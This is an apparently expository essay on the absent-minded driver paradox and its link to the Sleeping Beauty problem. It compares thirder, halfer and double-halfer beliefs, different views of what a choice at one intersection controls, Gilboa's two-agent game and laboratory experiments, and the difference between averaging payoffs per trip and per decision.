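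Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, maps the driver onto Beauty by having him toss a fair coin to decide whether to exit, so that p = 1/2. Exiting at the first intersection corresponds to heads, since he then has one occasion to wonder where he is, and continuing corresponds to tails, since he then has two. The first intersection corresponds to Monday and the second to Tuesday. Thirders give Monday 2/3 and halfers give it 3/4, as in the table above. The driver's coin is tossed after he arrives, while Beauty's is usually tossed before she wakes. Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, considers this difference inessential, because Beauty's coin has no effect until Tuesday morning and the experimenters could toss it on Monday instead.

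The two rules also correspond to two general principles for reasoning from one's own existence, which Nick Bostrom named. Under the self-sampling assumption, an agent should reason as if it were a random member of some reference class of observers, or of moments of observation, in the actual world. If the class contains exactly the driver's moments at intersections, each trip keeps its probability and he is equally likely to be at any intersection on it, which gives trip-weighted beliefs. Under the self-indication assumption, an agent should also favour possibilities in proportion to how many observers in its position they contain. A trip with two intersections then gets double weight before the driver splits that weight equally between them, which gives frequency beliefs.

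Whether self-sampling matches halving depends on the reference class. If the class also includes one moment in the bar, being at an intersection is some evidence for a long trip over a short one, because two of the three moments in a long trip are at intersections, compared with only one of the two in a short trip. Under the best plan, the probability of being at the first intersection is then 7/11, or about 0.64, which is between the halving and frequency values. As the driver adds more moments that every trip shares, the probability moves towards the frequency value of 3/5.

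### The case for frequency beliefs

A driver with frequency beliefs is right about his location as often as he expects to be, counting over all his visits. *The Solution to Sleeping Beauty*, a forum post, simulates Beauty's experiment many times and records the day and the coin's result at every awakening. Each tails run adds two entries and each heads run adds one, so the share of heads entries approaches a third. Conitzer's slides include a practical version, in which cheap roadside sensors with no memory detect wildlife. Deer typically set off a sensor twice and birds once. If deer and birds are equally common, a third of the alarms come from birds, so a designer who wants a probability that is accurate across alarms would give 1/3 to a bird at each alarm.

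Halfers can accept all these frequencies. The coin lands heads in half of the experiments, and repeating the experiment doesn't by itself show whether Beauty should count experiments or awakenings.

Elga reaches 1/3 without counting. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, she should give heads 1/2, because it would make no difference if the experimenters tossed the coin that evening. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should treat Monday and Tuesday as equally likely. Both conditions hold only if she gives 1/3 to each of her three possible situations. The same reasoning works for the driver at any p. Let x be his probability for being at the first intersection on a long trip. His probability for being at the second must also be x. If he learned that he was at the first, with his random draw still to come, he should expect to continue with probability p, so his total probability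 for being at the first must be x/p. Since x/p + x = 1, x is p/(1 + p), and the first intersection gets 1/(1 + p).

The main objection to frequency beliefs is that they change the probability of heads without any apparent evidence. On Sunday, Beauty gives heads probability 1/2 and knows that she will wake up, but when she wakes up she gives it 1/3. The driver has the same problem. In the bar, he gives probability 1/3 to leaving at the first exit, but at an intersection he gives it 1/5, although he would have reached an intersection on any trip.

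Thirders reply that Beauty does learn something, namely that she is awake today. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, supports this with an analogy in which she has a lucid dream on each day. While dreaming, she can't tell which day it is or how the coin landed, so she gives 1/4 to each combination of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday. When the experimenters wake her, she can rule out the combination of heads and Tuesday, and ordinary conditioning lowers her probability of heads to 1/3. It is harder to apply this reasoning to the original case, where Beauty has no dream in which to hold the earlier belief. A halfer can say that without the dream, she never had that possibility to rule out.

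### The case for trip-weighted beliefs

In Schwarz's (2008) version of the halfer argument, the driver has no information about how the toss at the first intersection comes out, so his belief about it should match the known chance. He should therefore still give probability p to being on a long trip. Dividing this equally between the trip's two intersections gives p/2 to being at the second and leaves 1 − p/2 for being at the first.

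This rests on the idea that an agent should keep its beliefs until it learns something relevant. Schwarz (2015) acknowledges that forgetful agents can't always do so. If Beauty sees clouds on Monday, then on Monday evening she is confident that the sky is overcast on at least one of the two days. On Tuesday morning she is no longer confident of this, although she has learned nothing that bears on it. Schwarz holds that this doesn't weaken the principle for the step from Sunday to Monday, when she has not yet forgotten anything. The driver has also forgotten nothing when he reaches the first intersection, but he must have the same belief at the second, where he has forgotten passing the first.

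A more serious problem for halfers arises when Beauty learns the day. On waking, she gives 1/2 to heads and Monday, 1/4 to tails and Monday, and 1/4 to tails and Tuesday. If the experimenters tell her that it is Monday and she conditions on this, her probability of heads rises to 2/3. Lewis accepted this result, even when nobody has tossed the coin yet. The driver faces a similar problem if a signpost identifies the first intersection. His probability of continuing there becomes p/(2 − p). If p = 2/3, he expects to continue with probability 1/2, even though he knows that his random device will make him continue with probability 2/3.

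### Double halving and the second coin

Many halfers reject Lewis's 2/3. These double halfers keep the probability of heads at 1/2 both before and after Beauty learns that it is Monday, so she cannot reach her new belief by conditioning on the day. In the table below, Beauty's figures come from *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment* (Pust, 2023), and the driver's follow from the same views with p = 2/3.

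| View | Beauty's probability for heads: Sunday, on waking, told it is Monday | Driver's probability for leaving at the first exit: in the bar, at an intersection, told it is the first |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/5, 1/3 |
| Lewis's halfer | 1/2, 1/2, 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Double halfer | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Trip-weighted beliefs at a single information set are compatible with either kind of halving, which differ in how the agent updates when he learns more. If the driver learns that he is at the first intersection and conditions his trip-weighted belief on that, he follows Lewis. If he instead applies the trip-weighting formula afresh to an information set containing only the first intersection, he is a double halfer, because every trip passes through that intersection once and so keeps its original probability. This is why Tewolde and colleagues call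 the rule generalized double halving.

Their formula also gives probabilities only to complete paths, so a double halfer needs a further assumption to divide a path's probability among its points. Trip-weighting divides it equally. Schwarz (2015) notes that some halfers reject equal division for Beauty and suggest that she should be certain on Monday that it is Monday, and on Tuesday that it is Tuesday. The driver can't follow this suggestion if he must have the same belief at both intersections.

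In 2012 Michael Titelbaum published an example meant to embarrass double halfers. The experimenters toss a fair coin on Tuesday as well as on Monday, and the second toss has no effect on anything. When Beauty wakes up, she considers whether today's coin will land heads. It will if today is Monday and Monday's coin lands heads, or if today is Tuesday and Tuesday's coin does. A halfer already gives the first case probability 1/2, so any positive probability for the second puts the total above 1/2. If she gives 1/4 to its being Tuesday, the second case adds 1/8, for a total of 5/8. A thirder gets 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. Titelbaum imagines the experimenters putting the coin in Beauty's hand. She knows that it is fair and that nobody has tossed it yet, but as a halfer she is more than 50% confident that it will land heads.

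The original driver runs into this even without an added coin, because he already makes a random draw at each intersection. Under the best plan, each draw comes up "exit" with probability 1/3. With trip-weighted beliefs, he gives probability 4/9 to his present draw coming up "exit", which is the sum of 1/3 for the first intersection and 1/3 × 1/3 for the second. With frequency beliefs, he gives it probability 3/5 × 1/3 + 2/5 × 1/3 = 1/3.

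Pust accepts Titelbaum's calculation but denies that it counts against double halfers in particular. Beauty knows that today's toss is fair, which supports giving heads a probability of 1/2. She also knows the chances for the experiment as a whole. With probability 1/2, she is awake for only one toss, which lands heads, so today's coin is certain to land heads. With probability 1/4, she is awake for two tosses, one heads and one tails, so today's coin lands heads with probability 1/2. With probability 1/4, she is awake for two tosses that both land tails, so today's coin cannot land heads. Together these give 5/8. Both calculations start from known chances. When two such calculations conflict, the usual rule is to prefer the one based on the more specific description, but here neither description includes the other, because one is about a toss within an experiment and the other is about an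 experiment. Pust concludes that known chances do not settle the question, and that thirders have no better claim to their 1/2 than halfers have to their higher figure.

Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, answers that the conflict shows only that at least one calculation is wrong, and that thirders can say which. On waking, Beauty learns that either it is Monday or Monday's coin landed tails. This is evidence about Monday's coin, so she can no longer assign its outcomes their original chances, and Pust's second calculation fails. Nothing she has learned is relevant to today's coin, the one in her hand. A double halfer must hold that her evidence is relevant to today's coin but not to Monday's, and Ackermans finds no argument for that.

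Ackermans's argument is the stronger of the two, but it relies on the thirder's claim that waking up is evidence, which he again defends with the example of a dreaming Beauty. Pust has argued elsewhere that nobody can condition on facts about what day it is "today", and on that view Beauty has no earlier belief to compare. Anyone who rejects the claim about waking can still use Pust's reply, but they must then accept a probability of 5/8 for a fair coin that hasn't been tossed.

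### Both problems in one framework

Baratgin and Walliser (2010), in *Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver*, put the two problems into a single formal framework and find that Elga's and Lewis's answers differ by one parameter in Beauty's prior probability. The list of instances used earlier for the driver makes it easy to see how one number can separate them. Let w be the prior probability of "heads, and it is Tuesday", a time when Beauty is asleep. Heads as a whole has 1/2, so "heads, and it is Monday" has 1/2 − w. Waking up rules out the sleeping instance, and her probability for heads becomes

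(1/2 − w) / (1 − w).

This is 1/3 when w = 1/4 and 1/2 when w = 0. Unlike the halfer, the thirder thinks Beauty might have found herself in the sleeping instance.

Baratgin and Walliser associate Elga's answer with a "fuzzy-minded" Beauty and Lewis's with a "blank-minded" one, and they consider the fuzzy-minded reading more natural. They conclude that the driver's case supports Elga's answer, and hence frequency beliefs. Schwarz (2008) draws the opposite conclusion from the same case, because halving makes the expected payoff at an intersection equal to the one calculated in the bar. His calculation assumes that whatever bias the driver chooses now, he chooses at both intersections.

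## What a choice at one intersection decides

Schwarz's driver chooses for both intersections at once, but this is only one possible assumption. Even after forming a belief about where he is, the driver has to work out what his decision there affects. It may take effect only at this intersection. It may also bind him at the next one, if there is one, or be matched by the same decision at an intersection he has already passed. The right probability of continuing ranges from 4/9 to about 0.74, depending on which of these he assumes and how he forms his belief.

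### This intersection and any later one

Piccione and Rubinstein let the driver choose a new p for the rest of the trip. Let a be his probability of being at the first intersection. If he is there, the new p applies twice, and the trip is worth what it was worth in the bar. If he is at the second, it applies once: he gets home with probability 1 − p and reaches the motel with probability p. His expected payoff is

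a[4p(1 − p) + p²] + (1 − a)[4(1 − p) + p].

With a held fixed, the slope of this expression in p is 7a − 3 − 6ap. The best choice is therefore

p = (7a − 3)/(6a),

or 0 if that is negative. It equals 2/3, the best plan, only when a = 1, so the driver keeps to his plan only if he is certain that he has not passed an intersection yet. Piccione and Rubinstein find such certainty unreasonable in someone who meant to continue two times in three.

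With frequency beliefs, a driver who left the bar planning on p = 2/3 has a = 3/5, and the formula gives 1/3. He calculates an expected payoff of 1.6 if he keeps to 2/3 and 1.8 if he switches to 1/3. But if he switches at every intersection, his average payoff per trip is V(1/3) = 1, which is less than the 4/3 he would get from his original plan.

He can't rest at 1/3 either. If he regards that as his rule, a rises to 3/4 and the formula gives 1/2. From there he goes to 5/12 and then to 11/24. Putting a = 1/(1 + p) into the formula turns it into

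new p = 2/3 − (old p)/2,

so his revisions alternate between too high and too low, by half as much each time, and close in on the value that reproduces itself. That value is p = 4/9. It is the only rule that the driver would not want to revise at an intersection, given the belief that goes with it. Followed throughout, it pays V(4/9) = 32/27, or about 1.19.

Piccione and Rubinstein state this result as a 5/9 probability of exiting. In their reply to their critics, they once mistakenly give 5/9 as the probability of continuing.

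One can defend fixing a while p varies. The driver followed the old rule at any earlier intersection, and nothing he decides now can change what he did there. The next intersection is still ahead, and people who make a decision usually expect to carry it out. But this driver will not remember his decision. Something would have to carry the new p to the next intersection, and if he noticed there that his rule had changed, he could infer that he had already passed an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein admit that their test assumes the agent can commit himself, and that this assumption is naive if he knows he may revise again. They offer the test as a way to evaluate plans, not as a model of how anyone decides.

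In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein make the test more concrete. The driver carries a program that computes the rational strategy, and he runs it at each intersection. After giving its answer, the program prompts him to type Y to act on it, or N to replace the program with one that continues with some fixed probability p* from now on. A rational driver with a rational program should presumably type Y whatever p* is. But if the program prescribes the best plan, and he believes he typed Y at any earlier intersection, N has the higher expected payoff for every p* strictly between 0 and 2/3. Only a program that prescribes p = 4/9 would lead him to type Y whatever p* is.

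Much here depends on the condition about earlier intersections. If a driver would type N now, he would presumably have typed N at the first intersection too, so the old program would no longer have been running when he reached the second. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves add that it is easy to devise another test that the 4/9 rule fails.

### This intersection only

Economists already had a way to limit what a choice covers. In 1956 Robert Strotz proposed analysing an agent whose wishes shift over time as a group of separate selves, each taking the others' behaviour as given. The usual version assigns one self to each information set. This doesn't limit the driver's choice, because he has only one information set and so a single self would control both intersections. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore added a modified version, which they credit in part to discussions with Robert Aumann and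 Roger Myerson. It amounts to one-point control, because each visit has its own self and the driver assumes that his "twin-self", if it has to act, will follow the original rule whatever he does now.

Aumann, Hart and Perry consider it the only correct approach. As Piccione and Rubinstein quote them, they base this on two observations. At one intersection, the driver can determine what he does there but not what he does at the other, "where he isn't". He also knows that any reasoning that is sound at one is sound at the other. He therefore expects to choose the same p at the other intersection. Since he can't change what he does there from here, he holds that expectation fixed while he compares exiting with continuing at this one.

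Under the best plan he is at the first intersection with probability 3/5, and if he continues from there he will continue again with probability 2/3. His two actions are worth:

- exiting: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- continuing: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

Both actions are worth the same, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. For any other p, exiting is worth 4p/(1 + p) and continuing is worth (4 − 2p)/(1 + p). Continuing is better when p is below 2/3, and exiting is better when p is above it. The best plan is therefore the driver's only stable plan, meaning the only one he could not improve by changing his action at a single visit. In this sense, Aumann and colleagues hold that the decision that is optimal in the bar remains optimal on the road.

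The driver who wanted to switch to 1/3 had the same belief and also valued the original plan at 8/5. The extra 1/5 he hoped to gain came entirely from the possibility that he is at the first intersection, continues, and then exits at the second more often than he had planned. If he doesn't assume that he will exit more often at the second intersection, he gains nothing by lowering p here.

One-point control has its own drawback. Continuing and exiting both have an expected payoff of 8/5, so any mixture of the two is equally good, and the driver has no positive reason to continue with probability 2/3. He does so because that was his plan, and the calculation gives him no reason to deviate. This is a familiar feature of equilibria in which players randomise, but it means that a driver who had forgotten his plan could not choose it by comparing the two actions.

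He also needs the right belief. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that exiting and continuing are equally good only if he assigns the first intersection a probability of exactly 3/5. With trip-weighted beliefs he assigns it 2/3. Exiting is then worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he would abandon the plan, this time by driving on.

The driver also needs a random device. Without one, he can only plan to exit or to continue, and he has a reason to break either plan. If he has planned to continue, he still wants to exit when he reaches an intersection, as in the original paradox. If he has planned to exit, he must be at the first intersection, and under one-point control continuing is worth 4 because he expects to exit at the second. One-point control therefore does not remove the version of the paradox that Piccione and Rubinstein think strongest.

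Another oddity of one-point control is that the driver tests his plan against an option no plan could include, in which he uses one probability at this intersection and a different one at the other. The requirement that the two probabilities match returns only once he finds that he doesn't want to deviate.

### Two agents in place of one driver

Itzhak Gilboa builds one-point control into the description of the problem. In his view, no path in a well-formulated decision problem passes through two points of the same information set, so the driver's tree is badly drawn. He replaces it with a game between two agents who share the driver's payoffs. Chance decides, with equal probability, which of them will act at the first intersection, and the other acts at the second if the trip gets that far. The game has no planning stage, and an agent who is called on to act doesn't know which intersection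 it is.

Let the agents continue with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Averaging over the two orders in which they may act, each expects

2p₁ + 2p₂ − 3p₁p₂.

The slope of the expected payoff in p₁ is 2 − 3p₂. If the second agent continues with probability 2/3, this slope is zero, so the first agent's choice makes no difference to the expected payoff. The same is true with the agents swapped. So p₁ = p₂ = 2/3 is an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. It is the only equilibrium in which both agents behave alike, and its expected payoff is 4/3, the same as that of the driver's best plan.

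Gilboa's game also makes the belief less contentious. An agent is certain to act if it is first, but acts only with probability p if it is second, because the other agent may already have left the highway. Being called on to act is therefore evidence about its position, and ordinary conditioning gives a probability of 1/(1 + p) that it is at the first intersection. This equals the driver's frequency belief, which conditioning could not settle in the driver's own case. Barton Lipman showed that Gilboa's agents end up doing the same calculations as the driver in the analysis by Aumann and his colleagues.

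But the game has other equilibria. In one of them, one agent always exits and the other always continues. If the agent who continues is first, they get home and receive 4. If the agent who exits is first, they receive 0. The average is 2, which is 50% more than the best the driver can do. A single driver can't copy them because he would need to know at each intersection which of the two agents he was.

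Piccione and Rubinstein take this as a sign that Gilboa has changed the problem. They mainly object that his game settles the matter by definition, because an agent in it cannot control what happens at another intersection. They also doubt that anyone in the driver's position would think of himself as two selves, equally likely to go first, each taking the other's choice as given.

### The driver in the laboratory

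People can play Gilboa's game without losing their memory, which gives it a clear advantage over the driver's problem. Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argue that the standard methods of experimental economics cannot make subjects absentminded, and they test the two-agent version instead. Two people form a team, and both receive the payoff for where the trip ends. One decides at the first exit and the other at the second, but neither knows which exit is theirs or whether the other has already acted.

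In one treatment, the experimenters repeatedly matched each subject with a new partner at random. Behaviour came close to the symmetric equilibrium, which coincides with the driver's best plan, and Huck and Müller report strong support for this prediction. In the other treatment, the same two people played together repeatedly. Deck and Sarangi (2006) report in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab* that these pairs settled into a pattern in which one partner exited and the other stayed on the road. The payoffs would lead one to expect this, because the arrangement is worth 2 on average and two people with a shared history can coordinate on it, while strangers have no way to agree on who should exit.

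Deck and Sarangi object that the second person brings in motives the driver does not have. Subjects are gambling with someone else's money as well as their own, and other experiments suggest that people like to leave others a decision to make, which would make them exit less. A more basic limitation is that each subject really did control only one exit. The experiment therefore tests whether people find the equilibrium under one-point control, not whether a lone forgetful driver has only that control.

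Deck and Sarangi wanted to study individuals who forget, so they distracted their subjects. They recruited 54 students, often in busy places such as the student union, and gave them handheld computers. Every five seconds a new screen showed a simple highway map with a payoff at each exit and at the end. The subject chose whether to exit or stay while also matching a letter for ten cents. Each of the 15 maps appeared twice, never in a row. The choice on a map's first appearance counted for the first exit, and the choice on its second appearance counted for the second. In a memory test afterwards, subjects judged which maps they had seen before. Leaving out the maps from the first and last periods, they averaged 7.53 correct answers out of 14, where guessing would give 7.

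One map paid 1 dollar at the first exit, 5 at the second and 2 at the end, which is the driver's problem with a dollar added to each ending. Of the 51 subjects who answered both times, 65% took the first exit when deciding one screen at a time, 14% took the second and 22% stayed to the end. Under the best plan, only a third would have taken the first exit. Later, without the time pressure, subjects chose one action to apply at both exits. For this map, 54% chose to stay although they had taken the first exit before. Deck and Sarangi conclude that these subjects were caught in the paradox.

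The exit rate is closer to the 5/9 of Piccione and Rubinstein's test than to the 1/3 of the best plan, but this is not enough to conclude that subjects held a particular view of what they controlled. In the memory test, subjects claimed to recognise more than half of the maps that were new to them. Someone who wrongly thinks he has seen a map before will believe he is at the second exit, where leaving is right on any view of what he controls. Subjects also exited too often when doing so clearly lost them money. On a map that paid 2, 5 and 4 dollars, always staying is the best plan even for someone who can randomise, yet 64% took the first exit and its 2 dollars. Deck and Sarangi call the behaviour on this map perplexing.

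### Limits on what the driver may revise

In *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (1997), Pierpaolo Battigalli looks for a position between assuming that the agent controls all her future actions and assuming that she controls only her present one. He starts from agents who forget what chance did, as in the match-nature game. The best plan in that game is to go on only if chance moves right, and then to choose R. But if chance moves left, the agent would like to go on and choose L for a payoff of 3.

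Battigalli finds it hard to make sense of this wish, and he argues the point with a close variant of the game. When the agent makes the final choice, she sees nothing that conflicts with her plan. She will therefore assume that she has kept to it, conclude that chance moved right, and choose R. If she goes on after a move to the left in the match-nature game, she will therefore get −6 instead of 3, so she does better to stop as planned. This is even clearer if the agent is a team in which one member sees the chance move and another makes the final choice, because the second member would take going on as a signal that chance had moved right.

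The agent can also revise what she will do at points her plan would never reach. Suppose the plan was to end the problem at once, and she goes on instead. Her later self can infer that the plan no longer holds, because it would never have brought her there. Battigalli therefore lets an agent who reviews her plan change both her present action and her behaviour at any information set the plan would not reach. He calls a plan constrained time consistent if no such change would make her better off, and proves that every best plan meets this condition. With perfect recall, the condition is the same as ordinary time consistency.

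The driver has only one information set and every plan reaches it, so he can control only his present action, and Battigalli's condition gives p = 2/3. This adds little to the case for one-point control over the driver's second intersection, because on that question Battigalli adopts the treatment that Aumann and others had defended and says he has nothing to add.

Piccione and Rubinstein agree that his condition suits a team whose members communicate badly, but they deny that people who transmit information badly must also transmit orders badly. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to order it to fire. Similarly, a person may be unable to memorise a long situation report but remember what she concluded from it. If the agent in the match-nature game can remember "choose L" without remembering why, her wish to revise makes sense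 after all. The driver, though, could also infer from a remembered order that he had passed an intersection, if he could only have given himself that order at one.

In one of the four versions of time consistency that Joseph Halpern considers, the driver reconsiders his plan only when he first reaches the information set, so he must be at the first intersection. Then a = 1, the formula (7a − 3)/(6a) gives 2/3, and he keeps his plan even if his choice also applies to any intersection ahead.

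Piccione and Rubinstein find this hard to justify. The driver might reason that if he wants to change the plan, he must be at the first intersection, since he would have changed it at the first opportunity. But the belief that supports keeping the plan is hardest to justify when he wants to keep it, because he would have found the plan equally good at an earlier intersection and can't tell whether he has passed one.

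### Every intersection at once

The driver's situation is the same at each intersection, including what he knows and how he reasons. All-visits control therefore assumes that whatever rule he settles on now, he settles on at every visit, including any he has already made. *Absent-Minded Driver Dilemma*, a LessWrong page, compares his position with Newcomb's problem, in which someone chooses between boxes that a reliable predictor has already filled according to a forecast of the choice. In both problems, decisions made in two places are correlated, but the driver's poor memory produces the correlation without a predictor.

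If the driver has no random device, this assumption removes the paradox. He is again comparing exiting at every intersection with continuing at every intersection, so he should continue, as he planned in the bar.

With a random device, the answer depends on the driver's belief, which must now change with p. With trip-weighted beliefs, his expected payoff at an intersection is V(p), so he chooses p = 2/3. With frequency beliefs, it is 2V(p)/(1 + p), the average payoff of a trip when each trip counts once for every intersection on it. A disastrous trip has only one intersection while the others have two, so he puts too little weight on the disaster and exits too readily, choosing p of about 0.53.

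The table gives the rule that each assumption about control leads to, together with what it pays as judged from the bar.

| What the choice covers | Frequency beliefs: p | Payoff | Trip-weighted beliefs: p | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This visit and later ones, belief held fixed | 4/9 | 1.19 | 1/2 | 1.25 |
| This visit only | 2/3 | 1.33 | about 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Every visit, belief changing with p | about 0.53 | 1.28 | 2/3 | 1.33 |

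Aumann and his colleagues accept that the driver will reason alike at both intersections, but they deny that he can use this. They argue that, because he is absentminded, he can coordinate his actions at the two intersections only before he sets out. They dismiss the idea that his decision at one intersection could affect what he does at the other as a "mysterious psychic process". They also challenge Piccione and Rubinstein to produce an explicit scenario in which the paradox arises.

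Piccione and Rubinstein ask in return what mysterious process could convince the driver, who knows that he may soon face identical circumstances, that changing his action now is a single event with no bearing on what he will do then. They also ask what justifies assuming that a rational person acts as if he were made up of independent agents. They answer the request for an explicit scenario by pointing out that nobody could produce an explicit barber who shaves all and only those who do not shave themselves. They argue that they have already given a scenario if it may include the way the driver reasons, and that one required to start from assumptions that guarantee consistent behaviour will by definition contain no paradox.

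This is a good argument against the claim that one-point control is the only possible reading, but it doesn't show that the reading is mistaken. Piccione and Rubinstein ask what a change of action now is evidence for, while Aumann and his colleagues ask what it causes. The driver can accept that a change here would be evidence of the same change at the other intersection, and still leave that intersection out of his calculation because nothing he does here affects his choice there. Causal decision theorists advise him to do that because they count only an act's effects. Evidential decision theorists also count what the act indicates, so they would include the other intersection.

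The reply is also hard to reconcile with the 4/9 rule. If identical circumstances make a change of mind now a sign of what the driver will do at the next intersection, they make it equally a sign of what he did at the previous one. He then cannot hold a fixed while he varies p, because a depends on how likely he was to continue there. The argument from identical circumstances leads to all-visits control, while the 4/9 rule needs a choice that applies to later intersections but not earlier ones. A mechanism such as the replacement program could supply that, because it governs only the present intersection and later ones.

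Piccione and Rubinstein find some appeal both in the reading where a self controls one visit and in the reading where it expects to repeat its present rule, but they regard neither as valid everywhere. They agree with Ken Binmore that the right way to proceed will stay mysterious until there are satisfactory models of players as algorithms. Such a model would at least specify what happens to the driver's rule when he changes his mind. He has one-point control if he overrides the rule for one intersection, and control from there onwards if he rewrites his program. If he is running a fixed program, the same input produces the same probabilities each time, so he cannot do one thing at one intersection and plan another for the other.

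## Whether the driver's calculation mixes two points of view

The driver values the trip differently once he is on the road, even if he never considers changing his plan. In the bar, the best plan has an expected payoff of 4/3. At an intersection, he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first, where the rest of the trip is worth 4/3, and 2/5 to being at the second, where it is worth 2 because he has passed the disastrous area. His expected payoff is now 3/5 × 4/3 + 2/5 × 2 = 8/5.

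Grove and Halpern (1997) discuss this puzzle in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*. In a passage that Piccione and Rubinstein quote, they point out that the driver, while in the bar, would think 4/3 a fair offer for giving up the trip, but knows he would refuse it as soon as he reached an exit. They hold that, with absentmindedness, the expected value of a game to someone in the middle of it is not well defined without further assumptions. For the driver, one must decide whether to average over trips or over decisions.

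### Averaging over trips and over decisions

Suppose the driver makes 900 trips with p = 2/3, and the results match the probabilities exactly.

| Ending | Payoff | Trips | Decisions | Payoffs added up by trip | Payoffs added up by decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | 0 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Home | 4 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Motel | 1 | 400 | 800 | 400 | 800 |
| All | | 900 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 2,400 |

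The average payoff is 1,200/900 = 4/3 per trip and 2,400/1,500 = 8/5 per decision. Both figures are correct. The second is higher because it counts each trip that reaches both intersections twice, and only those trips have a nonzero payoff.

The same shift occurs when nobody is choosing how to drive. Aumann and colleagues describe a passenger in a car that leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections, which he cannot tell apart. At the start, his probability of reaching the end of the highway is 1/4. At an intersection, it is 1/3 under frequency beliefs. Someone offers him a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car reaches the end. The ticket loses $5 on average at the start and gains $3.33 at an intersection. He should refuse it at the start and buy it at the first intersection, even though he was certain from the start to reach that intersection.

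This is sensible because he will buy a ticket at every intersection he comes to. Half the time he ends up with one losing ticket, a quarter of the time with two losing tickets, and a quarter of the time with two winning ones. His average gain per trip is 1/2 × (−30) + 1/4 × (−60) + 1/4 × 140 = $5. The tickets pay out separately, so he should judge their price by the average per decision.

The offer to give up the trip works differently, since the driver can accept it only once. If he turns down 1.5 at every intersection because he values the trip at 1.6, he averages 4/3 per trip. He could have had 1.5 per trip by accepting at the first intersection.

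Aumann and colleagues add an example without absentmindedness, in which a passenger's probability for one ending is 1/3 at the start and is certain to become 1/2 later. Three equally likely roads would produce these numbers if the road to A passed a church, the road to B passed a mill, the road to C passed both, and the passenger at one landmark could not remember whether he had passed the other. He would rule out B at the church and A at the mill, so at either one he would give C a probability of 1/2.

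Trip-weighted beliefs keep the driver's valuation at 4/3, which is why Schwarz favours halving. They would not help this passenger, though. He passes each landmark at most once, so trip-weighted beliefs give the same answer as frequency beliefs.

### The rule with the highest average per decision

Suppose the driver now looks for the rule that makes his average payoff per decision as high as possible. With rule p he makes 1 + p decisions on an average trip. Counting each trip's payoff once for every decision gives 2V(p), since the trips with only one decision pay 0. The average per decision is therefore

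W(p) = 2V(p)/(1 + p) = (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p).

Schwarz derives the same function from frequency beliefs and all-visits control. The slope of W is zero when

(8 − 12p)(1 + p) = 8p − 6p²,

which simplifies to p² + 2p − 4/3 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. There W is about 1.67, compared with 1.6 under the best plan.

The driver achieves this higher average by making fewer decisions. Over 900 trips, moving from 2/3 to 0.53 lowers his total payoff from 1,200 to about 1,148 and his number of decisions from 1,500 to about 1,375. The average rises because the number of decisions falls by a larger proportion than the payoff. He gains nothing from making fewer decisions, so the higher average is no reason to prefer 0.53. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, nevertheless defend 0.53 with an argument about bets.

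The 4/9 rule also starts from frequency beliefs, but it holds the belief fixed while choosing p and then requires the two to match. In the LessWrong post *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, dadadarren (2021) mixes the two calculations by substituting 1/(1 + p) for the belief and then claims that the resulting payoff is highest at p = 4/9. If the belief varies with p, the payoff at p = 4/9 is 64/39, or about 1.64, and is still rising.

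### Getting the best plan back

In *The absent-minded variations*, a story posted online, the narrator keeps waking up inside different versions of the driver's problem. In one version, exiting at the first intersection leads to an extra stop that looks the same as the intersections, where the payoff is 0 whatever the narrator does. Every trip now includes exactly two decisions, so the average per decision is 2V(p)/2 = V(p), which is highest at p = 2/3. The extra stop changes no trip's payoff, yet it moves the answer from 0.53 to 2/3. An agent who cares only about how trips end should not choose differently because of such a stop.

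A reader's comment below the story helps to locate the error. The reader weights the intersections by how often the driver visits them but does not divide by the total number of visits. Continuing is worth 4 − 3p more than exiting at the first intersection, and 3 less at the second. With weights of 1 and p, the overall advantage of continuing is

(4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p.

This is the slope of V(p), which is zero at the best plan. Dividing it by 1 + p would not change where it is zero, so frequency beliefs do no harm to a driver with one-point control, who compares two actions while the rule, and hence the number of visits, stays fixed. The division matters when a driver compares rules, because the number of decisions depends on the rule.

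The driver can also correct the count without an extra stop, by dividing each trip's payoff equally among its decisions and then maximising the total. A trip that ends at home contributes 2 at each intersection, and one that ends at the motel contributes 1/2. The first intersection therefore contributes p(4 − 3p)/2 on average. The second contributes an average of (4 − 3p)/2 if he reaches it, which happens with probability p, so its overall contribution is the same as the first's and the two add up to V(p).

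He needs both steps. If he divides the payoffs but still averages over decisions, he gets V(p)/(1 + p), which is again highest at p = 0.53. If he takes the total without dividing the payoffs, he gets 2V(p), which is highest at the right p only because the first exit pays 0. If that exit paid 1 instead, the expected payoff per trip would be 1 + 3p − 3p², which is highest at p = 1/2, but the undivided total would be 1 + 7p − 6p², which is highest at p = 7/12.

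### Doing without a probability for "here"

dadadarren draws a more radical conclusion from the driver's wrong answers, namely that he should never have assigned a probability to where he is. The argument goes as follows:

- The driver understands "here" only from his own perspective, as the place that is immediately present to his experience.
- Because this notion is primitive, it comes with no reference class over which to spread a probability. "Here is the first intersection" therefore has no probability.
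- The expected payoff at an intersection weights the two locations by exactly that probability, so it is meaningless.
- The planner in the bar needs no such probability. His calculation is the only legitimate one, and the driver learns nothing on the road that would justify changing the plan.

On this view, the driver's calculation at the intersection mixes two points of view, because it combines payoffs from a description of the road that anyone could give with weights for a "here" that only the driver can understand.

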